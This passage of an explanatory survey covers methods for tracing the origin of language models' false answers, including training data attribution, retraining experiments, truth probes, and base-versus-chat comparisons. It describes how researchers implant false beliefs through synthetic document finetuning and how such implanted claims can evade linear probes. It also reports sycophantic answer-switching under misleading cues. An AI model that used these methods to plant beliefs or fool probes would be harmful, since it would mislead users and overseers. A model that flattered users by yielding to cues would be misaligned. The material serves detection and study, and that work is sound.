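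The first row includes questions whose meaning was changed while the kind of answer stayed the same, such as asking which company Safari "was sold to" instead of which company makes it. A model that answers "Apple" to both is probably relying on the subject and ignoring the rest of the question.

These estimates are weaker evidence than a retraining experiment because they depend on assumptions that an experiment would not need. The formula is valid only if the researchers' diagram of what affects what is right. The researchers also assumed that they had measured everything that affects both the counts and the model's output, which no amount of data can confirm. The general popularity of an answer might violate this assumption. "France" is more likely than "Belgium" to be a subject's top answer, and a model may also favor it for other reasons, but the formula adjusts only for the number of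 shared sentences. The retraining results for OLMo 2 do, however, point in the same direction as these estimates.

### Ranking documents by influence

Training data attribution estimates which training documents influenced a model's answer. The ideal test would retrain the model once for each document, leaving that document out. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *DATE-LM* that this takes too much computation to be practical, and that even approximate versions require hundreds of retrained models.

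Most methods instead use gradients. The gradient of a piece of text describes how to change each of the model's weights to make that text more or less probable. If a document and an answer call for similar changes, training on the document should make the answer more likely. Imagine a model with two weights, where making "France" more probable requires raising the first weight by 2 units and lowering the second by 1. Document A would raise the first weight by 3 and leave the second alone, while document B would raise them by 1 and 2. Multiplying the matching changes and adding them up gives each document's score:

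$$A: 2 \times 3 + (-1) \times 0 = 6, \qquad B: 2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 2 = 0$$

Document A pushes the model towards "France", and document B has no net effect. An influence function adds a correction for how sharply the loss curves as the weights change:

$$\text{influence}(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L(z)$ and $\nabla L(q)$ are the gradients of the loss on the document $z$ and the answer $q$, and $H$ describes the curvature. Researchers can only approximate $H$ for a large model. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this rarely happens with neural networks.

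#### TrackStar

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended attribution to the scale of a full pretraining run. For each of 5,415 facts, its new method, TrackStar, ranked all 365 million passages in the training text of a model with 8 billion parameters.

Two tests compared TrackStar with keyword search. The first checked whether each method's ten highest-ranked passages included one that supported the fact. The second gave the model one extra training step on each of these passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

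| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found affected the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar chose raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences labelled as stating the fact.

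Some of the influential passages contained indirect evidence. For a question about the native language of a Dutch poet, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Others were about different people. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes guess from associations between names and nationalities when it lacks information about the person.

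The TrackStar study also traced 1,592 wrong answers to passages in the training text. For 28.5% of these answers, TrackStar found a passage that supported what the model said, often because the question had more than one right answer. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian". But only 7.1% of the top-ranked passages supported the wrong answers, and a much larger share only matched part of a name in the question or the answer. This suggests that many errors came from guesses rather than from documents containing the false claim.

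The extra training step measures how a passage would change a finished model. It doesn't show how the same passage changed the model during its original training. The model may have learned a fact so well from the passage that training on it again has little effect.

#### Later tests of attribution

DATE-LM compared attribution methods on several tasks and found that none was best at all of them. Jiao and colleagues argued that earlier tests had favored keyword search because the supporting documents used the same words as the questions. So they replaced names in the supporting documents with related but incorrect ones, such as "Microsoft" with "Google", and trained models on the altered text. The models could then learn a false claim, and the methods had to find its source.

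Gradient methods don't always rank documents better than simpler methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best gradient method found 63% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results, but so did a simpler method that only compares the model's internal representations of the texts. Keyword search found 31%, and one gradient method found only 23%.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified one reason for such failures. They trained models on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each fact. TRAK, a popular method, recovered about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but below 10% when there were 50. The useful evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole document diluted it.

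The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of an alternative loss based on the odds, $p/(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.99, the usual gradient is 1% as large. A clear statement of a fact that the model has learned well can therefore appear to have almost no influence. Across six methods, switching to the alternative and scoring only the ten most influential tokens in each document added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found.

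### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

This correction raises the possibility that documents stating a fact are the most influential ones after all, and that older methods failed to recognise them. Yu and colleagues tested this by removing documents and retraining. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model called mT5-small on about 1.6 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, then selected 50 facts that it had answered correctly only after this training. The data contained 11,522 examples that stated one of these facts. They removed either all of these or the same number of examples chosen by another method, and retrained the model:

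| Examples removed | Share of each fact's statements removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that stated the facts | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| Top keyword matches | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| Most influential, by the best method | 28% | 46 points | 14 points |

Every row has the same amount of text removed, so the differences come from which examples were missing. Removing the most influential examples did far more damage than removing every statement of the facts, even though it left most of those statements in place. The results for influential examples are averaged over eight seeds and the others over three, but the gap is much larger than the variation between runs.

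The last column shows that removing the influential examples also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types, such as other people's birthplaces, but hardly affected unrelated types. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of these examples taught the model how to answer that type of question, as well as the particular fact.

The statements may also have mattered so little because the model had already learned some of the 50 facts in pretraining but could not produce them in the required format. The examples would then have taught it how to express them. Removing every statement of a fact could do more damage in a model trained from scratch.

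*Under the Influence* also compared influence scores with the results of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one on the full text and one without the text that contained a chosen fact or grammatical pattern. This confirmed which text the model had learned it from. The examples that the influence methods ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

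Anyone investigating a false answer needs to distinguish documents that support it from documents that influenced it. A document that states "she was born in France" supports the claim, whether or not it affected the model. A document influenced the answer if the model would have been less likely to say "France" had that document not been in the training text. Such a document may never mention the woman, and might be one of thousands of true biographies of French people with similar names.

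Finding the false claim in the training text therefore doesn't prove that it caused the error, nor does its absence prove that someone tuned the model. In the surname experiment by Wang and colleagues, the training text contained no statements about the people whose birthplaces the models guessed.

### What retraining cannot show

Ablation can identify text that causes an error, but it can't show why that text was there. If removing the directory eliminates the error, we still don't know whether a careless clerk compiled the directory or someone wrote it so that models would repeat it. Restoring documents that a developer left out may correct an answer, but it doesn't show whether the developer omitted them to change that answer or to save money. Those questions require other evidence, such as emails, contracts or records of how the developer selected the text.

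The method also requires the training text. Elazar and colleagues could not analyse the released version of RoBERTa because its training data was not public. They trained their own version on Wikipedia and books instead, so their results describe that version. For most commercial chatbots, outside researchers have neither the training text nor the saved copies of the model they would need to repeat part of the training.

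An outside researcher can train an open model on text that was probably in a closed model's training data, for example by continuing the open model's pretraining on state media. If the open model develops the same error, the text can cause it without any tuning on the claim. But even if the two models' answers match perfectly, the closed model may have been trained on different text or acquired the error in post-training.

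## What can a model's internal activations reveal about the origin of an error?

Researchers who don't have a model's training text can still examine its activations if its weights are public. Activations are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a token. They might show whether the model represents a false claim as true, and roughly when in training it learned the claim. Either would be a clue to whether the error came from ordinary text or from fine-tuning.

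### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations at one layer. To build one that detects truth, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations, usually at the last token. They then look for a weighted sum of these numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones:

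$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot x - b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a cut-off, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Logistic regression adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. A simpler method, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

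Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged 3 and 2 for true statements and 1 and 1 for false ones. The mass-mean weights are the differences between these averages, 2 and 1. The cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the averages, $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1.5 = 5.5$. A new statement with activations of 2.8 and 1.4 scores 7.0, which is 1.5 above the cut-off, so the probe gives it a probability of $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%, of being true.

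A layer has thousands of activations, so a probe can fit its training statements without finding a pattern that holds for other statements. Researchers therefore test it on topics it wasn't trained on. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others. The best probe, trained on statements about the English meanings of Spanish words, averaged 93.5% accuracy on statements about cities and about which of two numbers is smaller. Its training set also included negated statements. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), earlier work found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements confuses truth with the absence of a "not".

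Another check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. It may still fit its training examples, but it should score about 50% on new ones. A higher score would point to a flaw in the test, such as the same examples appearing in both the training and test sets.

A probe that passes both checks may still detect something other than truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe that ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, but cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. That would be a serious problem for studying imitative falsehoods, which are by definition likely in the training text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on statements reworded to look less like pretraining text, and concluded that models' representations of truth depend on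 a statement's superficial resemblance to that text.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, because activations carry many regularities that have no effect on the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes. The forum post describes an earlier study in which moving the activations along a truth probe's direction changed which statements the model classified as true.

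### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

To learn what deliberate tuning looks like in the activations, researchers need models in which they have planted a claim themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this mainly with synthetic document finetuning, which has four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasoning and consequences.
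2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, then write the documents and revise them.
3. Put a short tag at the start of each document, leave the tag out of the loss, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model on everything with the ordinary next-token loss.

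The experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, which cost roughly $80 to generate. The model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and direct weight editing. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim and kept the best one. To edit weights, they used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer involved in recalling a fact and changes that layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer about the subject. AlphaEdit needs short statements, so they broke each description into single-sentence claims.

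They tested 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example (all are false) |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
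| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

### How deeply the claim takes hold

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim resembles knowledge from pretraining. It covers how widely the model applies the claim, how well the claim survives challenges, and how the activations represent it.

Researchers measured how widely models applied a false claim by giving them tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. If the claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the task might be to write code for a smart oven, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used the false claims, although less often when the claim was egregious and the task was practical. Models edited with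 AlphaEdit mostly did not use them.

A model given a false claim in its prompt responded differently to challenges than a model trained on the claim. In one test, a system prompt stated that the model had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then correctly answered that the Kansas amendment had failed, but the model trained on synthetic documents still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Most trained models also maintained the claim through a four-turn debate with another model.

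In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning barely reduced agreement with the implanted claims, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. A false claim that a model maintains after careful reasoning could therefore still come from tuning.

Models learned egregiously false claims less firmly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

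Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every fine-tuning document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. It also made no clear difference whether the documents attributed claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or no institution. The results with the notice suggest that a model might learn a plausible myth during pretraining even from pages that warn against it, although fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim is far more concentrated than pretraining.

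### Does the model represent the claim as true?

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on the edited model, using 200 true and false statements assigning things to categories such as company, artist or plant. They then tested it on pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the correct answer. Implanting a claim counted as successful only if the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the correct one false. Random guessing would produce this result about 25% of the time.

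Prompting and synthetic documents both had high success rates for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. The standard probe can therefore give the same result for a claim in the weights and one in the prompt, even though the prompted model stops asserting the claim much more easily. If a probe labels a false answer as true, an investigator should first check that no hidden prompt supplied it.

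In the second test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They held out each of the 60 topics in turn, trained a probe on the other 59, and tested it on the one held out. They call this adversarial probing because they train the probe on examples of implanted falsehoods.

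The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five events before it. A linear probe can therefore fail to distinguish plausible implanted claims from genuine knowledge, though it usually detects blatantly false ones. The later events are an easy case, since nothing in the model's pretraining text contradicted them and the model often treated them as plausible even before it was trained on them. The three earlier events are stronger evidence because the pretraining text did contradict them.

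#### Probes that detect synthetic style

A probe can separate an implanted claim from genuine knowledge even if the model does not represent the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues warn that the probe may instead be detecting quirks of the synthetic documents. They included the 20 implanted truths to guard against this, because a probe that detected only synthetic text would label those false too. When the truths were left out, the probe was better at identifying the false events from before the cutoff, though it still missed some of these and all the later ones. This suggests that training on the synthetic documents leaves a trace unrelated to truth.

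The researchers also broke the probe's direction down into interpretable features. Some responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words suggesting that something is normal. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on this difference.

A trace of synthetic text would itself help show where an error came from. But this probe was trained on examples of implanted claims, which an outside investigator would not have for a suspect model. Ordinary websites also present odd claims as surprising, so their text could leave a similar trace.

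Slocum and colleagues compared implanted falsehoods with truths, but not with falsehoods the model had learned from ordinary text, which matter most here. Their results therefore don't show whether a probe could tell the two kinds of error apart. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model has adopted an implanted claim requires essentially the same tests as checking any other belief. It also suggests that whether a belief holds up across contexts depends mostly on its content and less on its origin.

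### Reading words instead of training a probe

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated Qwen3-8B's middle-layer activations into words as the model discussed a claim, and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. They made the translation with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how those activations affect the final output. This more recent method doesn't require training a classifier on true and false statements.

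These words appeared when the original model processed a false claim. In models trained on synthetic documents, the training had removed them for the claim that each model learned, but they still appeared for other false claims.

They also trained a single model on documents about thousands of claims, with a tag before each document stating its claim. This taught the model to accept whatever claim the tag contained. On simple questions, it adopted new false claims 65% of the time after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. The lens showed no sign of falsehood for these claims either, even though they appeared only in the prompt. So the absence of words like "false" doesn't show that a claim is in the weights, let alone how it got there.

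### Effects on unrelated facts

Implanting one false claim can change how a model represents others. The forum post trained two sizes of Llama 3 on documents supporting egregious claims, then used a probe to estimate the probability that each of 40 simple statements was true. One of the false ones was that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. These are the average probabilities for the model with 8 billion parameters (gaps may differ by 0.01 because of rounding):

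| Extra training data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False advice on baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| A false report of a new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The claim that sums vary by location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
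| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The gap shrank after training on each of the false claims. Further training can move the activations that a probe reads, so a probe trained on the original model might give misleading results. The gap was still smaller with new probes trained on the altered models, so this effect does not explain the whole change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting results from both the original and the retrained probes before concluding that a model's representations have changed.

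The mathematics problems shrank the gap more than the cake documents did, even though they contained no deliberate falsehoods. A smaller gap could therefore come from training on any unfamiliar kind of text. The test also used only 40 statements and had no repeated training runs.

The implanted claims spread unevenly to related statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's estimate for the claim about cakes rose by 0.38, while its estimates for statements that should follow from that claim fell by 0.02. For the claim about sums, the estimate rose by 0.54 for the claim itself and by 0.16 for the statements that should follow from it. When the estimate rises for a claim but not for the statements that follow from it, the cause might be shallow tuning, or the model might have read only one isolated sentence about the fact.

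Sutradhar and Roger found that, as another side effect, models trained on synthetic documents about a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. Measuring this damage requires comparing the model with a version that didn't have this training. Differences in activations between the two versions can also contain traces of the implanted topic.

### Errors that nobody implanted

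Tests on naturally occurring errors show why a probe's "true" label doesn't reveal an error's origin. Cheang and colleagues found that probes are much worse at detecting errors that depend on strong associations with the subject. The size of the activations may explain why. When Llama-3-8B made such an error, its activations for the subject's name were about as large as for correct answers. For errors without a strong association, they were up to about 5% smaller in the middle layers. Large activations seem to indicate that the model was trained on a lot of text about the subject, which is compatible with both true and false answers.

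Both a natural error based on a strong association and a successfully implanted claim can therefore resemble genuine recall in the model's activations. Probes also failed to flag guesses in the surname experiment.

Changing the question can provide evidence that reading the activations does not. In 2026, Tong and colleagues built a detector based on their keyword experiments. It finds the keyword that most affects the model's choice between two answers, removes it, and has the model answer again. Removing the keyword often strengthened the correct answer when the first answer was wrong, but more often left the model undecided when the first answer was right. On ScientistQA questions whose facts the model knew, the detector had an AUROC of 0.910.

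If removing a misleading word restores the right answer, the model evidently has the right information, and a competing association is a good explanation for the error. If it doesn't, the model may have learned a falsehood from its pretraining text or later tuning. In their framework, Tong and colleagues classify such errors as wrong knowledge, for which checking outside evidence works better than altering the question.

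Recovering the correct answer from a model's activations doesn't completely rule out tuning as the source of the error. Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on replacement answers still accepted the old ones as correct, so a tuned model could keep the original fact alongside the new claim. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the standard probe usually labelled the original fact false. The difference may be because their documents described a whole world in which the new claim was true.

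### When did the model learn the fact?

Evidence that a model learned a false claim late in training would make tuning a more plausible source of the error. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations contain such evidence.

They took facts about 16,000 historical figures, such as when each person was born and what they did, and replaced each name with a random string of letters so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about these people in pretraining. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each group's questions and answers.

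After the sixth stage, the researchers asked the model about each person using wording it had not seen in training, and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six groups lay roughly along a line, in the order the model had trained on them. The same direction also reflected training order in separate training runs with different data.

They then trained probes on 80% of the people to tell which of two stages a person came from, and tested the probes on the other 20%. The best probes separated the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy. Neighboring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. With more natural aliases and more varied sentences, accuracy in separating the first and last stages was about 80%.

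As expected, accuracy was 50% in the controls, where the researchers shuffled the labels, used a model without any fine-tuning, or mixed all six groups together from the start. They also matched the stages on 13 measures, including the size of the activations and the model's confidence, but none of these fully explained the signal.

#### What the signal measures

"Recency" is only an approximate name for this signal. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old group again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. When they trained it on a group for 15 passes instead of five, that group moved further toward the same end. A claim that the model has read many times might therefore look more recent than it is.

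The signal also fades with further training. After the six stages, another 30 epochs (passes through the data) on all the groups mixed together reduced accuracy in separating the first stage from the last to about 63%, or about 60% with the more natural text. That is still above chance, even though nothing in the mixed training rewarded the model for keeping the distinction.

In a further experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. For example, a person's birth date might appear in the first stage and their occupation in the second. Probes correctly identified the stage that contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. The stronger signal therefore seems to indicate when the model trained on a person, more than when it learned a particular fact about them. If a developer changed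 one claim about someone who already appeared throughout the pretraining text, a probe might not detect the change.

A model can be fine-tuned to name the training stage of an alias. It did so correctly for 79.8% of aliases left out of the fine-tuning, where guessing would score 50%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use this information when they answer ordinary questions.

#### Why late learning doesn't prove intent

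Even an accurate probe would produce many false alarms if late learning were rare. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 claims, 50 of which the model learned late, and the probe is right 90% of the time for both late and early claims. It flags 45 of the late claims and 95 of the 950 early ones, so only 32% of the flagged claims are late. At an accuracy of 63%, that share falls to 8%.

A model may learn a false claim late in training by accident. Developers add recent news, specialised documents and example conversations after the main pretraining run, and any of these could contain an unintentional error. An old claim can also look recent because it appeared again in that later text. Conversely, someone could plant false documents in the pretraining text, or mix them with ordinary text to weaken the signal in the activations.

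Training such a probe also requires examples of facts that the same model learned at known times, and these are rarely available for commercial chatbots. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on new facts might reveal a direction that also orders its older knowledge, but they left this for future work. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning, on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

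### What each probe result leaves open

The table applies when the model has given a false answer and the probe has passed tests on held-out topics and with shuffled labels.

| Probe result | Origins that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The probe labels the false claim true | False or one-sided pretraining text; a strong association or group pattern; successful tuning on a plausible claim; a claim supplied in the prompt |
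| The probe labels the false claim false | Tuning on a blatantly false claim; a competing association that overrides the right answer; post-training that changed the answer by accident; a question format that the probe handles badly |
| A probe trained on implanted claims separates this claim from genuine facts | Tuning with synthetic documents; synthetic or unusual text that the developer added for another purpose; an odd claim that ordinary websites present as surprising |
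| The claim appears to date from late in training | Tuning on the claim; a routine update with newer text; an accidental error in post-training data; an old claim that appeared again or more often |
| The claim appears to date from early in training | Ordinary pretraining text; false documents planted in that text; a later change to one fact about a familiar subject |
| The probe does no better than chance | Any of the above |

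## What does comparing versions of a model show about when an error arose?

A probe can only estimate when a model learned a claim. But when developers release both a base model and its post-trained version, researchers can ask both the same question and see which one gives the wrong answer.

### Asking both versions the same question

Suppose a chatbot gives France as the birthplace of 60% of a set of Belgian writers. If its base model does so for 58%, the error almost certainly dates from pretraining. If the base model does so for 10%, most of the error emerged later. The investigator should also ask both models about Swiss and Canadian writers. If the share of "France" answers rose just as much for them, a general side effect of post-training explains the increase better than tuning on Belgian writers does.

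The two versions need comparable prompts, but a chatbot is trained with special markers around the user's message, and a base model may not have been. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format. A cleaner approach is to give the base and post-trained models the same text, including a few worked examples of questions and answers.

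*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted a wrong answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models, but total errors grew far less. For Llama-3.1-8B, total errors rose from 9,947 to 12,090, while confident errors rose from 38 to 596. Post-training therefore mainly made wrong answers more confident, which can make a weak tendency in the base model look like a fixed belief in the chatbot.

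They then tested how much of this came from the chat format. These are the numbers of confident errors:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, same format as base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |

Dropping the chat format removed 49% of the increase in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. These figures don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes in the weights explain most of the increase. The format has this effect only because post-training taught the model to respond to it, so post-training is responsible either way. But an investigator who tested each version in only one format could badly misjudge how much the model's answers to identical text had changed.

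### What a wrong answer from a base model means

If the base model already makes the error, post-training didn't introduce it. The model may have learned a false claim in pretraining, or it may have the right information and fail to use it when answering.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on true and false statements, with and without negation. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly. Post-training repaired those answers. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers less accurate on average, although probes could still separate the two kinds of text well. These results fit with *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which found that base and post-trained models store facts in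 similar places and represent truth in a similar direction.

An error that clearly comes from pretraining could still be deliberate, if somebody chose or wrote the training text to produce it. Comparing the two versions would give the same result for a deliberate error as for an accidental one.

### Swapping the post-training data

An error that first appears after post-training can still depend on pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two influences with a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own and each other's instruction data, repeating every combination with three random seeds. A bias caused by the instruction data should be similar in models fine-tuned on the same data, while one caused by pretraining should be similar in models that share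 a pretrained model.

The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. One is belief bias, in which how believable a conclusion is affects whether someone accepts the argument as valid. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and compares the model's answers with and without the element meant to trigger the bias.

Belief bias on valid arguments appeared after fine-tuning, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After fine-tuning on their original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the data, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 still had positive ones. Without the swap, comparing scores before and after fine-tuning would have suggested that the instruction data caused the bias.

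To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and used the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how well the points formed groups. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Pretraining was clearly the better predictor, though a score of 0.104 means the groups overlapped a lot. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

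OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" here covers more than the training text. More importantly, these are biases in judgment, not false statements about the world. A single instruction example can state a person's birthplace, while a habit of reasoning probably takes many examples to change. Factual errors might therefore depend more on the instruction data than these biases do. An investigator could test this by training a second base model on the suspect chatbot's post-training data and checking whether it also starts to answer "France".

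### Susceptibility to misleading cues

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute a different set of biases mainly to post-training. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". They then counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the answer the cue suggested. Both versions of each model received identical prompts:

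| Model | Switches, base | Switches, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts rather than rates, and a base model that handles the prompts badly will have fewer chances to switch because it will get fewer questions right without the cue. However, the activations are consistent with the counts. In the four base models that rarely switched, the activations contained only a weak signal specific to the cue.

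Qwen is the exception, possibly because its developers used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this explanation but couldn't test it. It complicates any comparison of versions, because a base model can pick up the effects of another model's post-training from its own pretraining text.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that some of this susceptibility exists before post-training. It examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. To suit the base model, it stated the wrong answer as a plain fact instead of as a user's opinion. The heads that carry the stated answer already worked in the base model, and post-training more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest early ones, from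 0.051 to 0.116. The components that retrieve the model's own answer hardly changed.

These results are compatible with those from cross-tuning because Gupta and colleagues measured when a behavior becomes visible, while Itzhak and colleagues measured which part of training determines its pattern. A behavior can become visible in post-training even though its direction comes from the pretrained model, as happens with belief bias.

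### How true training examples can damage facts

A chatbot may get wrong a fact that its base model gets right, even if that fact wasn't in the fine-tuning data. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning on true but little-known facts made models 5–10% less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known facts.

In their most controlled test, researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama-7B on questions with only three answers: "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One version was trained on questions about well-known subjects, such as the company Chrysler, and the other on questions about obscure ones. They then tested both on questions with different answers, so repeating one of the three would always be wrong. The model trained on well-known subjects scored 44.5%, and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. The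 original model scored 20.1% with prompting alone, so training on obscure subjects still helped overall, but less than training on well-known ones.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified model that has one attention layer. To answer a question about someone's occupation, a model can use the person's name, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation. If the name brings little to mind, training shifts attention from the name to the type of question. This shift then affects questions about everyone. In the simplified model, an answer becomes wrong when

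$$\text{attention to the name} \leq \frac{d}{S}$$

where $S$ is how strongly the model has stored the fact and $d$ is a constant. Suppose $d$ is 0.2. A fact with a strength of 2 survives until attention to the name falls to 10%, but a fact with a strength of 0.5 is lost at 40%. If fine-tuning lowers attention from 50% to 30%, the model keeps the strong fact and loses the weak one.

Llama-7B behaved as this account predicts. It attended less to names after training on obscure subjects, and the gap in accuracy was widest for less popular test subjects. The account also predicts a bias toward generic answers, such as "actor", in place of the correct answers the model lost, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm that.

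### What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied facts that the base model did not appear to know at all. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples and took several answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

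The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A straight-line formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

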